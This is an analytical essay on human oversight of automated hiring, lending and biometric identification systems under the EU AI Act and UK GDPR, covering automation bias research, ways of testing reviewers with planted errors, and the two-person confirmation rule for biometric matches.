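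The plan for a technical standard on human oversight has changed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI, replacing a request from 2023. In December 2025, AESIA still expected a single standard to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. In February 2026, *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, also placed oversight in that standard. By May, the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging, and human oversight had become Part 3.

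The draft of Part 3, prEN 18229-3, came out in the summer. BSI's British edition, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 30 July. DIN's German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), followed on 7 August, with public comments open until 7 October. The standards bodies now have to deal with the comments and agree a final text. Following the finished standard will give providers a presumption of compliance with Article 14 only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

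According to the contents list published by DIN, the draft divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. This supports the view that a human need not approve every output. The draft has separate clauses on how quickly people must react, systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time, and overloaded overseers. It also has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. If the testing clause stays in the final standard, a provider that follows the standard will have to do more than warn recruiters about over-reliance.

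Another clause limits the risk that may remain when a provider leaves oversight to its customers. This matters in hiring because a software company might prefer to sell a scoring tool without oversight features and tell employers to be careful. According to DIN, the standard is mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service. It will therefore help the company in Lyon more than the retailer in Dublin. The retailer's best source on staffing should be the Commission's guidelines on deployers, once they are published.

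People outside the standards bodies have found this work difficult to follow. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure more transparency in how these bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight. A software company can easily afford that, but few job applicants will pay to read the text, even though they also have an interest in it.

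### Overseen, but still solely automated

The Dublin retailer's tool rejects 900 people in a week. One recruiter watches the dashboard, reads 50 of the rejected applications before the emails go out, and changes three results. If she has the five abilities and her checks are proportionate to the risk, the system may well satisfy Article 14.

If a UK retailer used the same tool in the same way, the other 850 rejections would be solely automated decisions under Article 22A, because nobody took part in them. The recruiter's work on the dashboard would not count, however good, because it concerns the tool as a whole and not those 850 people. The retailer could still lawfully use the tool on ordinary data, but it would have to give these applicants the safeguards in Article 22C.

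The retailer in Dublin has a harder problem because Article 22 of the EU GDPR still prohibits such decisions unless one of its exceptions applies, and oversight under the AI Act is not one of them. The retailer could therefore buy a tool that complies with the AI Act, staff its oversight well and still break data protection law.

Complying with Article 22A also doesn't guarantee compliance with Article 14. A UK recruiter who reads every application carefully before deciding can satisfy Article 22A even if her software has no dashboard or stop button. But a provider could not sell that software in the EU as a high-risk system, because nobody could monitor it properly. The recruiter might treat each applicant fairly and still not notice that the tool's scores for one group had been falling for months.

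### Part of the decision, or a check on the system

Baum and Laux distinguish these roles by asking what would happen if the human did nothing. If the process would stop, she is part of the decision, and they compare her to a gate. If it would continue but she can step in and change the result, she corrects the system, and they compare her to a switch. They read Article 22 of the EU GDPR as naturally calling for a gate and Article 14 as calling for a switch.

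A small change to the Dublin tool would move the recruiter from one role to the other. She is a gate if each rejection needs her click before it goes out, and a switch if rejections go out after 48 hours unless she stops them. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 puts these arrangements on neighbouring levels, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind.

UK law divides cases slightly differently. Under Article 22A, what a reviewer actually considered matters more than whether the decision needed her click to take effect. A manager who clicks "reject" for every red candidate without reading anything is a gate, because nothing happens until she clicks, but the ICO would treat those rejections as solely automated. A recruiter who reads an application during the 48 hours, agrees with the score and deliberately lets the rejection go out is only a switch. She arguably meets the ICO's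 criteria for that applicant, because she had the file, the power to change the result and a reason for leaving it alone.

Baum and Laux claim that well-implemented oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the human involvement that Article 22's wording seems to require. A person who must approve every result can do so without thinking, but an effective overseer must be ready and able to intervene.

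The claim that Article 14 oversight works better than Article 22 involvement compares good oversight with poor involvement, and good oversight will usually do better. A fairer test would give both roles to equally conscientious people with the same amount of time. Regulators and courts have also asked more of Article 22 than its wording might suggest. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court did not treat the mere presence of two reviewers as sufficient human involvement.

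Suppose the tool has rejected 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of the mistakes come from the fault over parental leave, and the other 40 have nothing in common. A recruiter has ten hours to review the rejections. If she reads randomly chosen applications at six minutes each, she will get through 100 and find about ten of the mistakes. If she instead uses the time to look for patterns and discovers the parental leave fault, she can have all 60 of those applicants reconsidered, six times as many.

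The result depends on the mistakes having a common cause. If all 100 were unrelated, staff looking for patterns would find almost none, while staff reading files would still find about ten. With 100 hours instead of ten, careful readers could find every mistake of either kind. So Baum and Laux are right where staff time is short and errors are systematic, which probably describes a lot of automated hiring, since software tends to repeat its mistakes. They are wrong about an applicant rejected because of a one-off mistake, because only someone who reads her file can help her.

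The two roles can also help each other. About six of the ten mistakes the reader found would involve parental leave, so an alert reader might spot the pattern too. But she could do little about it if she were only allowed to approve or reject the file in front of her.

The case for oversight is weaker still when the overseer reviews results after they have taken effect. Baum and Laux note that such a review changes how the system behaves in future but not the decisions it has already made. The parents whom the tool has rejected benefit only if somebody reopens their applications. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reverse an output, but it gives the parents no right to demand a reversal.

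Overseers may also get worse at the job. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 work on the "ironies of automation" that automation can leave people with a more demanding task and less practice at it. They add that long use of a system can change how its overseer thinks, and give the example of an intensive care doctor who has learned to judge danger by the warning software's criteria. A recruiter who has read only the tool's shortlists for three years might likewise come to think that a good applicant is one with a high score. She could still override the tool, but would have fewer ideas of her own about when to do so.

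In a small company, the same recruiter will often decide on applicants and oversee the tool. Baum and Laux warn that this creates conflicts of interest and makes automation bias more likely, because she is checking a process she helps to run. They suggest putting a second layer of oversight elsewhere in the organisation and designing the software to flag disagreements. The retailer could have recruiters judge a sample of applications before seeing the scores, and ask someone outside the recruitment team to review each month where the recruiters' judgements and the scores differ. That person would take no part in hiring decisions but would need the authority to have the tool switched off.

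## Testing whether the reviewer makes a difference

The UK GDPR and the AI Act both rest on the assumption that a trained person with enough time and authority will notice when software gets a case wrong. Psychologists have had reasons to doubt this for decades, and recent experiments with hiring and lending software provide more. An organisation can find out how good its own reviewers are, but the most obvious measure, the override rate, is of very little use for this.

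### How a recommendation changes the decision

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) explains that automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. A recruiter makes an omission error if she fails to act because the software raised no alert. She makes a commission error if she follows a wrong recommendation even though the evidence in front of her contradicts it.

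In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment with 528 people and 1,526 screening exercises. In each exercise, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers had checked beforehand that these four had work histories of similar quality. The fifth candidate was unqualified for the job, which helped to hide the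 purpose of the study.

The researchers also simulated the AI so they could control its bias. When participants had no recommendations, or recommendations that favoured neither group, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured either group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Previous experience of hiring made no difference, and even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," said Kyra Wilson, the lead author, in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

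These participants lost little by following the software. They had three interview places for four suitable candidates, so they had to reject someone suitable, and the recommendation usually determined whom. The experiment does not show that people would pass over a much better candidate because of a recommendation. But recruiters often choose between similar candidates, and a biased tool can do a lot of damage there without any single shortlist looking wrong, so a recruiter who approves one shortlist at a time may never notice the bias.

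### Professionals who ignored the software

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a different result. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to.

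The applicants were real people who had already done a task. Job applicants had added up numbers for five minutes, and loan applicants had decided how much of an investment's proceeds to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

About a third of the professionals decided without grades from a model. Another third received grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people which model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

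Neither model had much influence on the professionals' choices. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

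The models still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The fair model did not reduce nationality bias, partly because people overrode it in favour of the applicants they already preferred.

So these reviewers disagreed with the software constantly, had a warning about its bias, and still let some of that bias through. They also made worse choices. Most would have earned more by following either model every time. (The researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, so the advice may have been better than a lender or employer could expect in practice.)

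The two experiments are hard to compare directly. In the American one, the candidates were equally good and a recommendation could break the tie, while the European professionals saw a grade for each characteristic and could dispute it. In both experiments, people did not reliably separate good advice from bad.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar finding from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combining them reduced performance in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the person, but improved it where the AI was not better.

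A person and a model working together can fail to beat the better of the two and still improve on the person alone. But a lender whose model predicts repayment better than its loan officers should expect some of their overrides to make decisions worse. The software in those studies is now old, and as models improve, more organisations will be in that lender's position.

### Whether the laws ask for something people cannot do

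Green thinks such evidence undermines the laws themselves. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including the GDPR and the manuals for American risk assessment tools, and found two flaws in the policies.

First, people mostly can't do what the policies require. They trust wrong predictions, reject right ones, and often override recommendations in harmful ways. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

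The second flaw follows from the first. If officials believe a person will catch the mistakes, they can adopt a system they would otherwise have thought too unreliable. Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required written warnings and relied on the judges' discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. If a tool needs many overrides, he says, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

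He also argues that oversight moves blame downwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who ends up with it a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human overseer can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the organisation that bought the technology and the company that sold it.

According to Green, this happened in Detroit after police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, which the chief called "sloppy", and the detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen to use a system with that record.

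The recruiter in Dublin who oversees a hiring tool is in a similar position. Her employer has her training certificate, her written authority to stop the tool and a log of every result she did not override. These records help the employer prove that it complied with the AI Act. If the tool rejects parents for months, the records also make it easy to say that she should have noticed.

### What better organisation can change

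The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. In its paper, it calls the belief that human oversight can make up for a system's defects a common mistake, and says overseers should not serve as "convenient scapegoats". After a missed error, an organisation should ask why its alerts, procedures or workload let the error through. The EDPS does not reject human oversight, but adopts four conditions for it from earlier research: the overseer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override, and the intention to protect the people affected.

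At least one of these was missing in several well-known failures. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded them for sending more notices.

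These cases are good evidence that a failed check doesn't prove checking is impossible, but weaker evidence that a reasonable workload and sensible targets would have solved the problem, since nobody tried them. Green himself mentions a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

Another reply is that accuracy is not the only reason to involve a person. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness. An applicant may reasonably want somebody to listen to her explanation and answer for the refusal, even if that person predicts repayment no better than the software. She benefits only if the person does listen, and a clerk who just presses "confirm" adds neither accuracy nor empathy.

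Some of Green's objections remain even if reviewers get better. He points out that if a system is unjust even when it works, as critics say of predictive policing, effective oversight makes the system harder to oppose. He would require a public body to justify the system in writing before adopting it, show evidence that people can oversee it, and obtain public approval. A private lender has no electorate to ask for approval, but it could still produce the evidence. It would also be wise to measure how many mistakes its officers catch, although neither Article 22A nor Article 14 expressly requires this.

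### Two reviewers with the same override rate

A lender's software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. Reviewer A changes 40 decisions, 35 of which were wrong. Reviewer B also changes 40, but picks them at random. Since 5% of all the decisions are wrong, B can expect to correct about two.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results changed | 40 | 40 | 0 |
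| Override rate | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Wrong results corrected | 35 | about 2 | 0 |
| Right results made wrong | 5 | about 38 | 0 |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | about 4% | 0% |
| Errors left at the end | 20 | about 86 | 50 |

Reviewer A removes more than half of the errors, while reviewer B leaves the lender with more errors than it would have had without any review. The override rate doesn't show this difference because it is the same for both reviewers.

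A target for overrides would make matters worse. If the lender told its officers to change at least 4% of results, a busy officer could comply by behaving like B. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the rate of agreement doesn't show whether the disagreements were right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment disagreed far more often than A or B.

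The lender has to know what share of the errors A caught, which ordinary records don't show. They show that A changed 40 results, and the lender could check those files and learn that 35 of the changes were right. But it would still not know about the 15 errors A missed, because they are among the 960 results that nobody changed. To estimate the share, the lender has to plant known errors or check a sample of the unchanged results, preferably both.

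### Planting errors and auditing results

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes both methods. It suggests measuring how often staff detect errors as well as how often they override the system, introducing simulated anomalies, and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. Airports have tested screeners in a similar way for years. Their X-ray software sometimes inserts a fake weapon into the image of a bag, then immediately shows the screener whether she spotted it.

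A lender could run the test like this:

1. Take old, closed applications and remove the names. Two experienced officers agree on the right result for each one without seeing the software's score.
2. Attach a wrong score to 50 of them. Some should be wrongful refusals and some wrongful approvals, with mistakes of the kind the software really makes.
3. Mix them into the normal queue, at the normal speed. Make sure that no result from a test case can reach a real person.
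4. Count the errors that the reviewers caught and missed, and the right results that they changed. Keep refusals and approvals separate.
5. Give the same files, without any score, to other officers and compare their decisions.
6. Have someone who has seen neither the score nor the reviewer's decision re-examine a random sample of real cases, both changed and unchanged.

A manager like the one in the ICO's hiring study might catch most wrongful approvals but almost no wrongful refusals. Counting refusals separately would reveal this pattern, which a combined figure of 50% would hide.

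The fifth step helps to explain a bad result. Suppose the officers who saw a wrong score missed 35 of the 50 errors. If officers without a score got only ten of the same files wrong, the score is probably misleading people who could otherwise do the job. If they also got 35 wrong, automation bias is not the main problem. The files may lack the information officers need, or the officers may need better training in lending. The hiring and lending experiments used the same comparison, and the EDPS checklist suggests testing staff from time to time without the system.

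A small test can mislead. If a reviewer catches seven of ten planted errors, her true rate probably lies between about 40% and 89%, using a standard 95% interval, so she could be mediocre or excellent. If she catches 35 of 50, the range narrows to between about 56% and 81%. A small firm may therefore have to combine results over several months or test its reviewers as a group.

The test can also overstate how well reviewers catch errors. If wrong scores are much more common in the test than in real life, reviewers will come to expect them. Crude mistakes, such as refusing someone with a huge income and no debts, are easy to catch, so a high catch rate on them is weak evidence that reviewers would notice subtler ones. The bias in the American hiring experiment was hard to notice because each recommended candidate was a reasonable choice.

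The lender can only plant kinds of errors that somebody has already thought of, so it needs the audit too. An audit could reveal an unforeseen problem, such as the software misreading parental leave. But auditing is a laborious way to compare reviewers. If the lender re-examined 10% of the 960 unchanged results, a rate the EDPS gives as an example, it would expect to find one or two missed errors for A and about five for B, a difference that chance could easily obscure.

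The lender also can't rely on outcomes alone, because it will learn whether the people it lent to repaid, but never whether the people it refused would have. An employer has the same problem with the candidates it rejected. For people who were refused or rejected, the auditor's fresh judgement is usually the best standard available, though it too will sometimes be wrong.

Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases and that missing one will not lead to discipline. Otherwise the test becomes another way to blame them, and a frightened reviewer may start to refuse or change anything doubtful. Neither law sets the number of errors a reviewer must catch, but she should at least correct more results than she makes wrong. Reviewer A easily meets that minimum, though 15 people still got a wrong result because she missed the software's error, and five more did because she changed a correct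 result.

### Judging before seeing the score

Asking a reviewer to reach a provisional decision before she sees the software's result is one of the better-supported ways to improve a single reviewer's decisions. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with algorithms, and calls the method promising but wants more evaluation. The EDPS also recommends considering it where time allows, and says doctors in some radiology departments already work this way.

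Having officers write down a decision before they see the score also leaves a record of when the score changes their minds. For example, an officer might write "approve", then see a low score and switch to "refuse". The lender can check a sample of these changes to find out whether the software usually makes officers' decisions better or worse.

The disadvantage is the time it takes. The retailer's hiring manager would still get through only 100 of her 1,000 applications, but she would judge those 100 for herself.

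### Reasons, workload and training

Requiring reviewers to give reasons is easy, but the usual practice of requiring them only for overrides may backfire. Allegheny County, for example, requires staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval when they override the screening tool. This may stop careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the easiest option, since staff can agree with one click. A lender worried about automation bias should ask for a short reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the tool. Green lists the Allegheny rule among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate, so the evidence for it is thin.

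Limiting workload has more support. The EDPS cites aviation research which found that time pressure can worsen automation bias, and its checklist proposes a maximum number of cases per shift, without giving a figure. A lender could find a suitable limit by planting errors in files and varying how long officers have to review each one. If officers catch 70% of the errors at six minutes per file, 65% at four and 30% at two, the lender should allow at least four minutes per file.

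People who have seen a system fail during training show less automation bias, according to the EDPS, but Green cites research showing that training cannot eliminate it. In the American hiring experiment, some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Taking it first made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. But they took the test and screened the CVs in the same study, so the result is weak evidence of how a recruiter would behave months after a training day.

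In interviews with 13 of the professionals after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, they complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had been right, and asked for feedback and clearer guidance on when to override. They also put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, so feedback about profits alone might make their decisions less fair. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Planted errors can provide such data within minutes, whereas a lender may wait years to see whether a loan goes bad.

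Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch a system's errors. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients with the help of machine recommendations. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. Other studies have found that explanations help when the task is difficult and the explanation is simple. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output, so providers will keep supplying explanations. They should test whether these explanations help people catch errors or merely reassure them.

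### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

A lender with few officers could also let them concentrate on the applications that are hardest for the software. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

To choose which applications to send to an officer, the lender needs a measure of the model's uncertainty. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses Shannon entropy. If the model gives an applicant a probability *p* of repaying, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is zero when the model is certain and highest, at one, when *p* is 50%. If the lender sends an officer every application with an entropy of at least 0.9, the officer will see applicants whose probability of repaying is between about 32% and 68%.

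Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applications fall in that range, and they include 30 of the 50 errors. An officer who spends six minutes on each needs 20 hours. If she catches 70% of the errors she sees, she corrects 21. If she spent the same 20 hours on 200 random applications, she would see about ten errors and correct about seven.

The method depends on the software being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. It would miss a fault like the one over parental leave if the model were confident about those rejections. Twenty errors remain among the 800 applications that nobody reads, so the lender should still audit some of those applications. An application that is difficult for the model may be just as difficult for the officer, who also cannot know whether the applicant will repay. She helps most when she has information that the model lacks, such as a letter from the applicant's bank.

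The method also creates a problem under the UK's test for human involvement, which applies case by case. The 800 confident results are solely automated decisions, like the retailer's 900 unread applications, however carefully the officer handles the other 200. The lender therefore owes the Article 22C safeguards to anyone refused among the 800.

The lender could involve a person in every decision only by spreading the officer's 20 hours over all 1,000 applications, which would give her 72 seconds for each. She would probably catch fewer errors, and the ICO might well regard much of her work as token review. For ordinary data, the lender would do better to admit that software decides the 800 cases, provide the safeguards and use the officer where she can help most. Article 22 of the EU GDPR gives lenders less freedom to do this.

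Sargeant and colleagues analyse two versions in which a person decides every case. In "selective abstention", the software hides its uncertain predictions, so the officer decides those cases unaided. In "selective friction", the officer sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Both are easier to reconcile with Article 22A than skipping 800 files, but they require enough staff to consider all 1,000.

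Selective abstention also raises a problem of discrimination. Models are often less certain about people from groups with little data in the lender's records, so those applicants would more often go through a slower process that depends on the individual officer. This could amount to indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 unless the lender can justify it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The same objection applies to a lender that sends only uncertain cases to its officers.

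Sargeant and colleagues prefer the yellow flag on legal grounds, because everyone goes through the same process and the officer still sees the prediction. They are not sure that it improves decisions. A hurried officer might treat the flag as a reason to refuse, even when the software's uncertain recommendation was to approve. A lender can check for this by adding flags to some of its planted cases and comparing the refusals for each group of applicants.

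## Requiring two people to confirm a biometric match

Even a good reviewer misses some of a system's mistakes, so the obvious remedy is to add another. The AI Act requires this only for remote biometric identification (working out who people are from their faces, voices or other bodily features without their taking part). Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on such a match until at least two people have confirmed it. The rule applies from 2 December 2027, although police and border authorities can be exempt.

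### Which systems the rule covers

Suppose some fans let off flares at a football match. Afterwards, the club takes faces from its stadium cameras and searches for them in a database of photographs, intending to ban anyone it identifies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give a very similar example of remote biometric identification. The system is meant to establish who someone is, it compares a face with a database, and the fans play no active part. Article 14(5) therefore applies. (Data protection law may still forbid the search, because a high-risk classification does not make a system lawful.)

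The club might also put a camera at the turnstile to spot fans it has already banned. The Commission's draft leaves this system out because each fan has to step in front of the camera to get in. Merely knowing about a camera does not count as taking part, so passengers who have read a notice about cameras on a metro station's ceiling are still passive. Presenting their faces at a ticket gate would count as taking part.

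This distinction has little to do with how much harm a mistake causes. If the turnstile camera mistakes an innocent fan for a banned one, he may miss the match, but Article 14(5) does not require anyone to compare the photographs, let alone two people. He can at least show his identity card there, while a fan whom the club bans by letter has to find out how to object.

The rule also excludes one-to-one checks, which confirm that someone is who she claims to be, as when an airport gate compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph. If the gate also searches for her face in a criminal database, the Commission would count that search as remote identification. *Recital 17* of the AI Act justifies excluding one-to-one checks on the ground that they are likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights. That is true of unlocking a phone, but less obviously true when a claimant cannot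 reach her benefits account because the software keeps rejecting her face. *EU biometric data regulation* (Kindt, 2025) explains that the GDPR remains the main law to comply with for these checks.

An earlier draft of the Act dropped the word "remote" as confusing, but the Czech presidency of the Council restored it in October 2022 after member states realised that the rules would otherwise cover fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions*. The scope of the two-person rule therefore comes at least partly from a wish to protect existing uses of fingerprints, and not from evidence about where a second checker helps.

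Within that boundary, the rule covers some fairly harmless uses. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive. Read literally, Article 14(5) would require two people to confirm that a clip shows a particular minister before the broadcaster labels it. Software that rejects job applicants, refuses loans or assesses benefit claims is high-risk and needs ordinary human oversight, but not confirmation by a second person.

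### What the two people have to do

At least two people must have "separately verified and confirmed" the match, and each of them needs enough competence, training and authority for the task. If either of the club's two checkers thinks the photographs show different people, the club cannot ban the fan based on the match. It can still investigate in other ways, such as by asking stewards whom they saw.

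The article covers any "action or decision" based on the identification, not only the final ban. Sending a steward to question the fan would presumably count as an action, so the club would need both confirmations first.

The wording does not cover disagreement between the two checkers. The club could ask a third person and act if she agrees with the match, since two people would then have confirmed it. But a club that kept asking people until two approved would also meet the wording, and this would defeat the purpose of the requirement. A sensible procedure fixes the number of checkers in advance.

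Under *Recital 73* of the AI Act, the two people can work for the same organisation or different ones, and one of them can be the person who operates the system. The club's security officer could therefore run the search, confirm the match herself and ask a colleague to confirm it too. The club could also use an employee of the software's supplier, although that employee may be reluctant to find mistakes in the software.

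The recital adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it "could be sufficient" for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically. This spares the club from writing a report on every match. However, a log entry cannot replace the verification itself, because Article 14(5) requires two people to verify the match, and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

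The provider has to build in the logging. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, the system must at least be able to record:

- when each use started and ended
- which database it searched
- the input data that led to a match
- who took part in verifying the result.

An investigator could therefore find out which two employees had checked a wrongly banned fan's photograph. The list does not include what each of them concluded, how long they looked, or whether the second could see the first one's answer. A provider can easily add these items. If the second approval came three seconds after the first for 40 matches in a row, the times alone would be good evidence that the second person was approving matches without checking them.

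Article 14(5) also sets a stricter design requirement than the rest of Article 14. For most purposes, the provider has to "enable" people to oversee the system, but here its measures must "ensure" that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match. A provider could come close to this by withholding the fan's name until two different people have logged in and approved the match. An instruction in the manual would be weaker, because a club in a hurry can ignore it.

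### What a second checker can achieve

Suppose the club's system produces 100 alerts in a season, of which 80 are true matches and 20 are false. One checker wrongly approves 30% of the false matches, so the club bans six innocent people. If a second checker is equally good and her mistakes are independent of the first one's, she approves 30% of those six, so 1.8 false matches get through on average.

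The 30% figure is plausible. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) summarises two tests in which untrained people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In the easier test, which used clear, front-facing photographs, 300 people correctly judged 88% of the pairs that showed different people. In the harder test, where pose, lighting and expression varied, 60 people correctly judged only 66% of such pairs. A single untrained checker might therefore pass between 12% and 34% of false matches.

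But the benefit is much smaller if the second checker tends to defer to the first. If she approves 80% of the false matches that he approved, 4.8 still lead to wrongful bans. The second check then prevents 1.2 wrongful bans, compared with 4.2 if the two checkers' mistakes were independent.

A second checker also blocks some true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of them, one checker approves 72 of the 80, and two independent checkers both approve about 65. The table compares these arrangements with one in which three people check every match and the club acts if any two approve.

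| Arrangement | False matches approved (of 20) | True matches approved (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| No human check | 20 | 80 |
| One checker | 6 | 72 |
| Two independent checkers, both must approve | 1.8 | about 65 |
| Two checkers, the second approving 80% of the first one's false approvals | 4.8 | about 65 to 72 |
| Three independent checkers, any two must approve | about 4.3 | about 78 |

Adding an independent second checker spares 4.2 innocent fans from a ban but lets 7.2 offenders go. This is worthwhile if banning an innocent fan is at least 1.7 times as bad as failing to ban a guilty one, and most people would probably think it is. Three checkers ban fewer innocent fans and miss fewer offenders than one checker does, but they ban more innocent fans than two who must both agree.

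The balance between sparing innocent people and losing true matches depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. If 80 of the 100 alerts were false, the second checker would spare about 17 innocent people and lose about two true matches. If only two were false, she would spare an average of 0.4 innocent people and lose about nine true matches. As face recognition improves, each second check prevents fewer wrongful actions and blocks more true matches.

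### Lookalikes and shared mistakes

The figure of 1.8 holds only if the two people do not talk to each other and every false match is equally hard to spot. The second condition is unrealistic.

Suppose five of the 20 false matches involve close lookalikes, and any checker has a 90% chance of approving each one. The other 15 are easier to spot, and the chance is 10%. One checker still passes six on average (4.5 lookalikes and 1.5 others). Two checkers who have never met and cannot see each other's answers will both approve about 4.2, because each lookalike has a 90% chance of fooling each of them. That is only slightly fewer than the 4.8 that get through when the second checker mostly defers to the first.

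Face recognition is likely to produce this problem, because the software picks out people who look alike. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers, who each judged 12 pairs of photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom one of four commercial algorithms had scored as similar, and three showed the same person. The volunteers did not see the algorithm's answer.

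Human checkers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that an algorithm would make on a relatively lenient setting, but 21% of those it would make on a strict one. A strict setting produces fewer false matches, but the ones that remain are harder for people to notice. The checkers' error rates also varied almost twofold between the four algorithms, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. An organisation that has to use human checkers could therefore help them more by choosing an algorithm whose mistakes people can see than by adding another checker.

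The volunteers did worse on true matches, accepting only 67%. If two checkers accepted true matches at that rate and made mistakes independently, both would confirm only 36 of the club's 80 true matches. That forecast is too pessimistic, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the true pairs that the algorithms had scored lowest and counted "I am not sure" as "different people". Since three quarters of the pairs showed different people, the volunteers may also have got into the habit of giving that answer. On the other hand, all the photographs were of high quality, which images from a stadium camera seldom are.

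Trained examiners would probably do better on both kinds of pair, so the club might gain more from training one checker well than from hiring a second, untrained one.

### Pairs who compare faces

Studies of face matching generally support using two people. In *Unfamiliar face matching*, Dowsett and Burton (2015) had people judge pairs of photographs alone and with a partner. Partners working together were more accurate than individuals, and working together also trained the weaker partner.

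In 2018, Phillips and colleagues tested 184 people, ranging from students to professional forensic face examiners, on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data by averaging the ratings that two people had given independently. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score, individuals averaged 0.80, pairs formed at random 0.87, and pairs chosen to get the best results from the whole group 0.96.

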